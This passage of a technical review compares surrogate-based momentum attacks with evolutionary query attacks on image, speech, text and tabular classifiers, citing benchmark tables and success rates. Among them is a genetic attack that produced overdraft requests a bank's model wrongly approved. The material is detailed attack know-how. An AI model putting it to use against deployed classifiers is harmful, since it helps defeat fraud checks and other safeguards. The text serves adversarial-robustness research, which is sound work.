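The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43% to 61%, with success rates of at least 97.7% both with and without it. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, the target most like the surrogate. With the coarse grid, which needs no surrogate, the further reduction was 29% to 46%. On Inception v3, the attack needed 1,119 queries with the weight λ fixed at 0.5, compared with 745 with an adaptive λ. The surrogate's gradient became less useful as the image changed.

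P-RGF also helped against some defences that alter the input. It succeeded 60.4% of the time against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, compared with 19.5% for RGF. Against one that removes noise, the two were almost equal, at 51.4% and 50.3%. Because Cheng and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, their results don't directly contradict those of Suya and colleagues, whose attacks on ordinary models were targeted.

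Later attacks need far fewer queries. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) describes a short algorithm that searches along the gradients of the surrogate's class scores. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images with a median of 6 queries. P-RGF needed a mean of 331 queries for the same pair of networks, though a few difficult images usually raise the mean above the median.

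Other methods use the surrogate in different kinds of search. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) uses a surrogate's gradient to guide an evolutionary search over the inputs of a trained generator of adversarial examples. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) uses the surrogate's loss as a first estimate of the target's loss, corrects the estimate after each query, and lowers the surrogate's weight if the estimate is poor. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), many such methods still depend on a surrogate that transfers well or on extra training before the attack.

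### When the target returns only a label

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use surrogates against targets that return only a label. They search for the direction with the shortest distance from the original image to a wrong label. Measuring that distance exactly takes several queries for each direction. An earlier method, Sign-OPT, needs only one because it checks whether a slight turn shortens or lengthens the distance, but not by how much.

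The main attack, Prior-OPT, exactly measures the effect of turning towards each surrogate's gradient, so a poor surrogate gets little weight. It tests random directions with a check that takes fewer queries, and merges them into one direction. Prior-Sign-OPT uses that check for all directions. The table gives the mean L2 size of the change to the image after a set number of queries to a vision transformer (ViT), so lower is better. The evolutionary attack is the label-only method Dong and colleagues developed for face recognition.

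| Attack | Surrogates | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary attack | None | 25.7 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 25.3 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 22.7 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 11.3 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 23.9 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

With two surrogates, Prior-OPT's untargeted changes were about half the size of the evolutionary attack's at both query limits. With only ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Prior-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate. The second surrogate, ConViT, is a transformer like the target and resembles it much more closely. The pattern was the same against Swin, another transformer, where the average change after 10,000 queries was 9.9 with no surrogate, 9.6 with ResNet-50, 4.9 with ConViT added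 and 2.6 with five surrogates. Against defended models, Ma and colleagues got their best results with two adversarially trained surrogates, which fits the earlier finding by Suya and colleagues.

In targeted attacks on ViT, Prior-OPT was worse than the evolutionary attack after both 8,000 and 20,000 queries, and adding a second surrogate didn't help. Prior-Sign-OPT beat the evolutionary attack, but by less than a tenth. The difficulty may be that a direction leading to the chosen label on the target often leads to a different label on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then have to pick a substitute label to compute the surrogate's gradient, which probably makes the gradient less useful.

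## Which family is stronger when both attack the same models?

If the attacker can send the target model thousands of queries and read its scores, a search that queries the target usually fools it on more images than a momentum attack built on a surrogate model. Momentum attacks can match the search when the attacker has few queries or sees only labels, provided the surrogate resembles the target. Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, which represent evolutionary search mainly with evolution strategies and random searches that keep a single candidate. None of the three tested a genetic algorithm or differential evolution.

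### Eight classifiers under one budget

In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 classifiers, eight trained on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. All but two had a defence.

The benchmark mainly reports curves, because a result at one budget can mislead. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain that two earlier studies reached different conclusions because they used different budgets. One found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and the other found no difference. The 2023 benchmark covers 55 ImageNet models but no query attacks, so it doesn't update the comparison between the families.

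For CIFAR-10, the 2019 benchmark also gives accuracies at a fixed L∞ budget of 8/255. MI-FGSM took ten steps on a surrogate, while the three query attacks, NES, SPSA and NATTACK, could use up to 20,000 queries per image. SPSA differs from NES mainly in how it draws its random directions. NATTACK learns a normal distribution around the image so that samples from the distribution are likely to fool the target. It draws 100 samples per step and works much like an evolution strategy.

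The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. It leaves out SPSA, which matched NES or beat it by up to 4.4 points on every model. In the last column, the attacker had full access to the target and ran MI-FGSM on it directly.

| Model | No attack | MI-FGSM, transferred | NES | NATTACK | MI-FGSM, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
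| ResNet-56, undefended | 92.6 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepDefense (regularised training) | 79.7 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 59.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble of three diverse networks | 94.1 | 70.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 16.7 |
| Certified training | 66.3 | 56.6 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 70.4 | 65.5 | 48.6 | 50.9 |
| TRADES adversarial training | 84.9 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
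| Random self-ensemble (added noise) | 86.1 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 48.6 | 25.1 |

NATTACK beat transferred momentum attacks on all eight models, and NES beat them on seven. On the undefended ResNet-56, all three query attacks reduced accuracy to zero, while MI-FGSM fooled the network on only about 23% of the images it had classified correctly.

The query attacks also needed much smaller changes. On ResNet-56, the median L∞ change that fooled the network was about 13 on the 0–255 scale for MI-FGSM, 1 for NES and 0.5 for NATTACK. A change of 0.5 is smaller than the gap between adjacent 8-bit values, so an attacker could use it only on a system that accepts unrounded pixels. Dong and colleagues found MI-FGSM's smallest change by trying different budgets against the target, which an attacker without queries couldn't do.

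The ResNet-56 comparison is unfair to momentum attacks because of the surrogate. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES model as the surrogate for every other target, because examples built on less robust models rarely fool adversarially trained ones. But an adversarially trained surrogate is a poor choice against an undefended network like ResNet-56. In a later ImageNet experiment, described below, switching from an ordinary surrogate to an adversarially trained one cut MI-FGSM's success on an undefended target from 52% to 16%. A better surrogate would probably have narrowed the gap on ResNet-56 but could hardly have closed it, since the query attacks succeeded completely.

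The test on the PGD-trained model is fairer, because the surrogate had the same architecture as the target and was also adversarially trained. MI-FGSM came within five points of NES but trailed NATTACK by almost 22. NATTACK even beat white-box MI-FGSM on five of the eight models and tied with it on two. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so 20,000 queries can apparently make up for the missing gradient.

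Momentum made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where MI-FGSM and I-FGSM differed by at most 1.2 points on any model. On ImageNet, with an ordinary ResNet-152 as the surrogate, momentum improved transfer. Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate more when images are large. The benchmark shows its ImageNet results as curves, without a table like the one for CIFAR-10.

The evaluation also included the label-only evolutionary attack from the face-recognition study. This attack works only with L2 distance, so its results can't show which family is stronger under L∞.

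### Why BlackboxBench doesn't rank the families

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues implemented 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks (16 score-based and 13 label-only) and ran 14,950 evaluations. Query attacks were limited to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted goals and 100,000 for targeted ones. All untargeted L∞ attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

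The success rates of the two groups aren't comparable, even though the attacks share a budget. The query attacks used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, and the transfer attacks used the 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. In the main results, a query attack's success rate is for a single target, an undefended ResNet-50, while a transfer attack's rate is an average over 17 targets, including the surrogate and three adversarially trained models.

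The best combination of transfer attacks had an average success rate of 78.5%. It paired SIA, which applies several transformations to a single image, with logit fusion, which Dong's team introduced alongside MI-FGSM. Almost all the score-based attacks reached a high success rate on ResNet-50. This suggests that querying the model helps, but some of the difference must come from the transfer attacks facing a harder set of targets.

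BlackboxBench shows that the success of query attacks depends heavily on the image. Some images resisted every query attack or took very many queries, and plots of the decision boundaries showed that these images lay far from any other label. Transfer attacks depend more on how well the surrogate matches the target.

Newer architectures were harder to attack with queries. Attacks on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 generally needed more queries, relative to their success rate, than attacks on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. But newer designs gave little protection against examples made on a surrogate from the same family. Examples also transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, so a similar architecture is not a reliable sign of a good surrogate.

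The strongest query attacks also used surrogates. MCG did best among attacks that see the model's scores, and CISA did best among those that see only its labels. Among random searches without surrogates, Square Attack did best with scores and RayS with labels. RayS therefore did better than the evolutionary face-recognition attack, which Zheng and colleagues class as a random search.

### Adversarially trained targets

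*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares the two more directly, running transfer and query attacks against the same models on 5,000 ImageNet images. All the attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual budget in transfer experiments. MI-FGSM took ten steps. Square Attack, which works much like the (1+1)-ES, had 1,000 queries per image, as did the label-only attack SignFlip.

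The table gives success rates in percent. Both MI-FGSM columns use a WideResNet-101-2 surrogate, one trained normally and the other adversarially. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, run here with white-box access, and its success rate roughly indicates how many images are vulnerable at this budget. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L combine adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining.

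| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 51.6 | 16.0 | 79.0 | 40 or less |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 50.5 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 20.6 | 4.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 26.0 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 26.0 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

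On the undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack's success rate was 27 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's. Using a smaller surrogate, WideResNet-50-2, raised MI-FGSM's rate to 57.8%, still well below Square Attack's. Adversarial training weakened both attacks, but it almost eliminated transfer from ordinary surrogates.

The robust surrogate changed the ranking on ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. MI-FGSM's success rate rose more than fifteenfold, and an attack that made no queries did slightly better than Square Attack with 1,000 queries. Square Attack still led on ResNet-18, which is less robust. As in the hybrid attacks of Suya and colleagues, the robust surrogate was much worse against the undefended model.

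Djilani and colleagues tried to explain the effect by comparing the models' gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed greatly. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models with the same kind of training but usually poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. In their analysis, adversarially trained models relied mostly on spatial frequencies in the image that ordinary models ignored. A change that disrupts the features one kind of model uses may therefore leave the other kind's features intact.

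The near-tie on the strongest models depends on the query limit. AutoAttack fooled Swin-L on 26% of images, about three times the rate of either black-box attack, so a longer search could have found many more vulnerable images. In the 2019 benchmark, NATTACK had twenty times as many queries and much smaller images, and it was nearly as strong as white-box attacks on adversarially trained models. Square Attack would probably have pulled ahead with more queries, but the results don't show how many it would need.

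A larger perturbation budget raised MI-FGSM's success rates, but not enough to overcome adversarial training. The next table shows these rates with the ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate.

| L∞ budget | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.8 | 1.5 |
| 8/255 | 77.3 | 3.5 |
| 16/255 | 88.8 | 10.5 |

Square Attack reached 79% at 16/255 with 2,000 queries, apparently on the adversarially trained model. The paper is unclear about which model this was, because it also describes a different attack as the only one to exceed 30% at very large budgets.

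The two benchmarks gave different results on whether more steps help momentum attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and related attacks did best with exactly ten steps and got worse with more, which they attribute to the accumulation of gradients from earlier steps. Using smaller steps largely removed this decline. Djilani and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 rose from 88.8% to 93.8% when they took five times as many steps at the largest budget. Their surrogate was a wider version of the target, so fitting the attack more closely to the surrogate may have done little harm.

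An ensemble of one robust and one ordinary model was unusually vulnerable to transfer attacks, although it ranked second among all ImageNet defences on RobustBench, a leaderboard based on AutoAttack. MI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate fooled it on 2.0% of images, which is still low but about four times the rate on Swin-L. A defence that ranks well against white-box attacks can evidently rank worse against transferred examples.

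One attack in this benchmark, TREMBA, combines an evolution strategy with surrogate models. It trains a generator of adversarial changes on several ordinary models, then uses NES to search over the generator's inputs with about 4,000 queries. It fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images but the adversarially trained one on only 3.6%, and quadrupling the number of queries raised the latter rate to 5.2%. At a larger perturbation budget of 16/255, it fooled the defended model on 32.7% of images, about three times MI-FGSM's rate. Extra queries may have helped so little at the smaller budget because the generator was trained on ordinary models.

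### Do examples found on one model fool another?

Lapid and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made by querying one model with their evolutionary QuEry Attack also fool a second model that the attacker can't query. They used 200 ImageNet images that both models had classified correctly. The examples transferred more often at larger perturbation budgets, and they transferred best from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. They suggest that this is because both networks rely on 3-by-3 filters. In the February 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 also worked better on VGG-16 than on the other undefended targets, so transfer may depend on similar factors in both families.

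The nearest evidence on whether one-pixel attacks transfer between networks is a test in which Vargas and Su moved successful changes to other pixels. At random positions, these changes rarely fooled even the same network. A change that depends so much on its position in one network seems unlikely to work reliably on another, but the test involved no second network, so it doesn't provide a transfer rate. Vargas and Su also point out that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

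In CIFAR-10 tests by Lin and colleagues, MI-FGSM's examples transferred better than BMI-FGSM's. ZOO and C&W, a white-box attack, had the lowest transfer rates in untargeted attacks, at 9.4% to 11.8% for ZOO and 8.2% to 16.5% for C&W. C&W looks for the smallest change that works, and it transferred poorly even though it has access to exact gradients, so a lack of gradients isn't the only cause of poor transfer.

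A likely cause is that many query attacks stop as soon as the target's label changes. The four-pixel classifier from the start of the report shows why this matters. "Ring" led by 2 points, and an attacker could reduce the lead by brightening the first and third pixels and darkening the second and fourth. Each unit of change removed 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 points, respectively. Suppose a second classifier has the same 2-point lead but loses 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 points per unit.

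A query search might brighten the first pixel by 1 and darken the second by 4. That removes 2.2 points on the first classifier, so the label changes and the search stops. The same change removes only 1.3 points on the second classifier, and the label stays the same. A signed-gradient attack with a budget of 4 moves all four pixels by the full 4. It removes 3.6 points on the first classifier and 2.8 on the second, so it changes the label on both.

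Using the whole query budget doesn't ensure that an evolutionary attack will transfer to a second model with different weaknesses. The search keeps any change that improves fitness on the target, without testing whether another model would respond in the same way. Momentum attacks can also overfit their surrogate, but an attacker can fuse several surrogates without using any queries. An attacker using evolutionary search could search on several models at once or continue after the first success, but both would use more queries.

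Zheng and colleagues measured how much two models share weaknesses. For each model, they estimated the probability distribution of adversarial changes to a given image, then computed how much the two models' distributions differed. Attacks transferred more often between models with more similar distributions. This measure predicted transfer better than similarity of architecture did.

### How the rules change the ranking

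An attacker who can't query the target before submitting the final image can't run evolutionary search on it, so momentum is the stronger option by default. Its strength then depends on the surrogate, with results ranging from 0.5% to 57.8% in Djilani and colleagues' tests.

An attacker who has a good surrogate and can also query the target should use both. In BlackboxBench, MCG and three other score-based attacks that use surrogates reached high success rates with the fewest queries. Their advantage was less clear at the smallest perturbation budget, 1/255, where MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all images, while NES succeeded on 79%.

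Queries are much less useful when the model returns only labels, without scores. With 1,000 queries on the undefended ResNet-50, the label-only attack SignFlip succeeded on at most 40% of images, fewer than MI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate. On the adversarially trained models, SignFlip did better than MI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate but much worse than MI-FGSM with a robust one. On Swin-L, for example, SignFlip succeeded on 1.7% of images, compared with 0.5% for MI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate and 8.9% with a robust one. Label-only attacks often need many more than 1,000 queries to shrink their initial change to the image.

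A limit on the number of altered pixels (an L0 limit) favours evolutionary search, because standard MI-FGSM changes almost every pixel at every step. None of the three benchmarks includes an L0 test, so they don't show how a momentum attack adapted to change only a few pixels would compare with the one-pixel attack.

Query attacks also have an advantage when the attacker wants a specific label, because the attacker can check whether the model's output is moving towards it. Transfer attacks once failed almost completely at this task. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a test that used Inception v3 to create 1,000 images per attack, then tried them on four other networks. Most of the targeted attacks transferred less than 0.5% of the time.

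In BlackboxBench, targeted transfer attacks had twice the perturbation budget of untargeted ones, generally more steps, and a loss better suited to the task. Most still did poorly, though methods that first retrain or adjust the surrogate narrowed the gap considerably. Targeted query attacks kept the smaller perturbation budget but were allowed ten times as many queries as untargeted ones, because most of these attacks would otherwise have failed on every image. The February 2026 benchmark found much higher targeted success on ordinary models, so the 2018 figures are out of date.

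### Defences that disrupt queries

Random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions, was the only defence in the 2019 benchmark against which MI-FGSM was stronger than NES. NES lowered its accuracy from 86.1% to 79.7%, whereas transferred MI-FGSM examples lowered it to 59.8%. NES needed a median change of about 75 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 11 for MI-FGSM.

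Dong and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's outputs. NES compares the scores of nearly identical images, so noise can hide the effect of the change. A transferred example doesn't depend on such comparisons. NATTACK still beat both attacks on this model, lowering its accuracy to 48.6%, probably because it samples much larger changes, whose effects stand out from the noise. On ImageNet, two defences that randomise the input also had higher accuracy than the other models in most tests of query attacks.

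Zheng and colleagues tested two defences that a developer can add without retraining the model. Random noise defence (RND) adds Gaussian noise to every input. Adversarial attack on attackers (AAA) alters the returned scores so that they lead a score-based search in the wrong direction. The tests used targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries:

- RND mainly made attacks more expensive. With enough extra queries, many attacks came close to their success rate on the undefended model.
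- AAA cut the success rates of score-based attacks markedly. It doesn't defend against label-only attacks.
- Adversarial training also cut success rates, while the number of queries per successful attack stayed about the same.

The defences weakened some attacks much more than others. The label-only methods RayS and SFA (SignFlip) succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence they were tested against. Two other label-only methods, OPT and Sign-OPT, often failed on every image. Among score-based attacks, MCG's success rate was only 10 to 15 percentage points lower than on the undefended ResNet-50.

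BlackboxBench didn't test RND or AAA against transfer attacks. AAA should have little effect on them, because a transfer attacker doesn't use the target's scores and AAA is designed to preserve the model's accuracy. RND might disrupt some transferred examples, since it changes the image that the model receives, but it can't interfere with a search that runs entirely on a surrogate.

Even ordinary image preprocessing can interfere with queries. Djilani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker didn't account for it. Attacks designed to account for it easily overcame this.

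A service could also try to detect attacks by looking for long runs of similar images, which most query attacks have to send and a transfer attack does not. If this worked, evolutionary search would be at a clear disadvantage, but none of the three benchmarks tested it.

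## Do these attacks work on classifiers of speech, text and other data?

Evolutionary attacks have fooled classifiers of speech, text, bank records and deepfakes, though the best-known success rate on text relied on changes that often altered the meaning. There is much less evidence for momentum attacks. The closest comparison of the two families is on tabular data, where each did better on about half the models. The momentum attack used the target's own gradients, however, so the result doesn't measure transfer.

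A momentum attack needs an input that it can change in small steps and a surrogate whose loss responds smoothly to them. Sound recordings and most sensor readings suit it as well as photographs do, since all of them are lists of numbers. Text is different because no word lies halfway between "kids" and "youngsters". An attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers a network uses to represent each word, but a small step usually ends at a point that matches no word. Tabular data, such as loan applications, is also harder to change in small steps because it mixes numbers with categories and often has rules that link one column to another. Evolutionary search needs only a way to vary a candidate and a score to rank the results, so it can swap words or table entries as readily as pixels.

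### Speech commands

In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a small network that recognises one-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". Their genetic algorithm works much like GenAttack and uses the probability the network assigns to the desired word as the fitness. It adds noise only to the lower 8 bits of each 16-bit sound sample, so no sample changes by more than 0.4% of the full range.

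The attack was tested on 500 one-second clips of spoken commands, with each of the nine other commands as a target, for a total of 4,500 attempts. It succeeded in 87% of them within 500 generations, in a median time of 37 seconds. When any wrong word counted as a success, it always succeeded. 23 people then listened to 1,500 of the successful clips and labelled them with the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% and something else 9.4%. The paper doesn't report how people labelled unaltered clips, so they may have misheard some of the 9.4% even without the noise. It also doesn't report the number of queries.

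*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) supports the result with a new run of the attack. Of 1,800 altered clips, 1,672 (93%) fooled the model, though this figure counts any wrong word as a success.

Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because speech recognisers first convert sound into frequency features, and they saw no efficient way to compute a gradient through that stage. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later found a way to do this. Their white-box attack made DeepSpeech, a system that transcribes whole sentences, output the chosen text every time. An attacker could therefore run MI-FGSM on a surrogate speech recogniser, but none of these speech studies measured how often the resulting examples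 would transfer.

### Longer phrases and noise that is out of step

Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech without using its gradients. They gave each of 100 recordings a random two-word target and ran a genetic algorithm for up to 3,000 generations. The final transcripts matched their targets exactly for 35% of the recordings and were 2.3 character edits away on average. The success rate is unsurprisingly lower than for the command classifier, since DeepSpeech can output millions of phrases and the classifier only a few words. DeepSpeech normally compares 500 possible transcripts, but the team made it pick the most likely character at each moment, so the usual version may respond differently.

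Their algorithm includes a "momentum mutation", but it has little in common with MI-FGSM. It sets the probability p that a sound sample mutates:

p ← a · p + b / |S_new − S_old|

Here S is the best score in the population, and a and b are constants. When the score stalls, the denominator shrinks and mutations become more frequent. This rule stores only how much to mutate, not the direction of past steps as MI-FGSM's running sum does.

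Once the transcript is within two edits of the target, the attack switches to estimated gradients, because by then only a few parts of the recording need to change. Estimating one gradient by testing every sample in a five-second recording would take 80,000 queries, so the attack tests 100 random samples at each step.

Noise that works in an audio file may fail if it starts slightly too early or too late. *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (Ishida and Ono, 2020) therefore scores each candidate noise at nine time shifts of up to half a second. With a population of 100 and a limit of 2,000 generations, one search can use 1.8 million queries.

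### Replacing words with synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to replace words. One target judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The other did textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search holds 60 altered texts for up to 20 generations. To make a child, it takes each word from one of two parents and then changes one more word:

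1. The attacker picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms.
2. The attacker finds its eight nearest synonyms and keeps the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best.
3. The attacker queries the target with each of the four and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the desired label.

A full run needs about 5,000 queries, at four queries per child. In one review, word substitutions such as "horrific" for "terrible" and "youngsters" for "kids" changed the classifier's verdict from negative to positive.

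The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and on 70% of 500 entailment examples, changing 23%. A greedy version that used the same word-replacement step but no population succeeded on only 52% of reviews. The paper doesn't report how many queries each method used, so part of the 45-point gain may come from a longer search.

The entailment task was harder because the attacker could change only the second sentence, which averages nine words, and at most a quarter of it. That allows two changes in a typical sentence. If every word has four acceptable synonyms, there are 9 × 4 + 36 × 16 = 612 possible versions, and an attacker could try them all with far fewer queries than a full genetic search uses.

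Twenty volunteers also read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23.

### How later work revised the text results

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test by asking people whether the changes preserved the reviews' meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), reviews altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.70, well below the 4 that the team considered acceptable. A grammar checker also found more errors in 32% of the altered reviews than in their originals. The two human studies are consistent, because a review can stay negative while its details change. The classifier was therefore still wrong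 about most of the altered reviews, but many of the changes weren't slight.

Morris and colleagues then compared the genetic search with TextFooler, a greedy attack that replaces words in order of importance. Both attacked BERT, a transformer language model, on 1,000 short film reviews. The strict rules required much closer synonyms and correct grammar.

| Rules for word changes | Genetic, success (%) | Genetic, queries | Greedy, success (%) | Greedy, queries |
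|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 95.0 | 3,226 | 91.1 | 77 |
| Strict | 12.0 | 4,432 | 10.6 | 27 |

The choice of rules mattered far more than the choice of search method. Under the strict rules, human judges agreed on average that the meaning was intact, and both attacks failed on almost nine in ten reviews. Evolutionary search raised the success rate by one to four percentage points but needed at least 40 times as many queries.

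*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared more searches, using the same synonyms and rules for each. The table shows results on BERT with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and no limit on queries. The Yelp reviews are long, and the film reviews are single sentences. The first three methods go through the words once. Full greedy search tries every replacement for every word before each change, and beam search does the same while keeping the eight best versions. Particle swarm optimisation is another population method, in which each text also borrows words from the best texts found so far.

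| Search | Yelp, success (%) | Yelp, queries | Film, success (%) | Film, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, random order | 53.9 | 118 | 53.4 | 24 |
| One pass, ranked by gradient | 53.7 | 94 | 53.4 | 24 |
| One pass, ranked by masking each word | 55.3 | 232 | 55.6 | 40 |
| Full greedy search | 63.2 | 1,480 | 59.4 | 69 |
| Beam search | 67.3 | 9,674 | 65.8 | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1 | 8,257 | 65.6 | 1,063 |
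| Particle swarm | 74.9 | 28,971 | 65.4 | 2,078 |

On the short reviews, the genetic algorithm beat greedy search but only matched beam search, which used less than a third as many queries. On the long reviews, it did slightly worse than greedy search and used more than five times as many queries. Particle swarm did best on the long reviews, so a population-based search can help with long texts if the attacker can make about 29,000 queries.

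The attack in the second row is the closest to a gradient attack. The gradient doesn't identify which synonym to use, but its size may show which words matter most. In this test, using it saved a few queries on Yelp but did not raise the success rate. Yoo and colleagues took the gradient from the target itself, so their benchmark doesn't show whether a surrogate's gradient would help.

Adversarial training didn't protect the text classifiers either. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to 25,000 training reviews and found no benefit, though the altered reviews were only a small share of the data. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to 9,595 training sentences, and BERT was still about as easy to fool.

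### Overdraft requests at a bank

Tabular data poses a different problem, because a change that fools the classifier can also make the record impossible. Suppose a form lists a monthly income of 4,000, monthly repayments of 1,000 and a debt ratio of 0.25. An attack that raises the income to 4,200 and lowers the ratio to 0.20 makes the record invalid, because 1,000 divided by 4,200 is about 0.24.

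*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) studied a model that the bank BGL BNP Paribas uses to approve or reject overdrafts. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. A tree's output jumps at fixed thresholds and is flat between them, so it has no useful gradient. The team therefore trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked this surrogate.

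PGD examples built on the surrogate changed the forest's decision in 17.3% of attempts, and C&W examples did so in 80%. Gradient attacks can thus transfer from a neural network to a different kind of model. But none of the altered requests satisfied the bank's rules, so none were usable.

Their own attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that changes only the 16 of 46 features that a customer could influence. It minimises

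fitness = 2 · f₁ + f₂ + 100 · f₃ + 1000 · f₄

where f₁ is the probability of the correct decision, f₂ is the L2 distance from the original request, f₃ is 1 divided by the overdraft amount, and f₄ measures how badly the request breaks the rules. The large weight on f₄ steers the search towards valid requests, but it can pass through invalid ones on the way.

For 8.45% of the overdrafts it started from, CoEvA2 found valid requests that the model wrongly approved, about 13,000 examples in all. Each search ran for 10,000 generations with a population of 40, half of it new each generation, so it took about 200,000 queries. The surrogate attacks needed no queries during the search, but training the surrogate required the forest's decisions on the bank's training data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest on CoEvA2's examples, the same attack failed.

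The zero for gradient attacks reflects the team's setup, in which neither PGD nor C&W accounted for the rules. A fairer test would give both families of attack the same information about which records are valid.

### Momentum and evolution on the same tables

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, ran such a test. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, penalises broken rules and repairs the record after every step. It also uses a form of momentum:

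xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

Here z is the point an ordinary gradient step would reach. The attack moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move. Unlike MI-FGSM, it has no sign step.

The evolutionary attack in the comparison was MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) had tested on credit, botnet, malware and phishing data. Both attacks had an L2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of records that five neural networks still classified correctly on two of the four datasets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the figures were 66% to 70% for credit and 95% to 98% for botnet traffic.

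| Network | Credit, CAPGD | Credit, MOEVA | Botnet, CAPGD | Botnet, MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 10.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 24.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| STG | 55.5 | 55.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 6.3 | 0.8 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

CAPGD was stronger in ten of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, MOEVA was stronger in eight, and they tied in two, though a few of the margins were tiny. CAPGD failed completely on the botnet data, which has 360 rules, even with more steps. MOEVA improved with a longer search. With ten times as many iterations, the combined attack described below reduced RLN's and VIME's accuracy on botnet traffic to zero.

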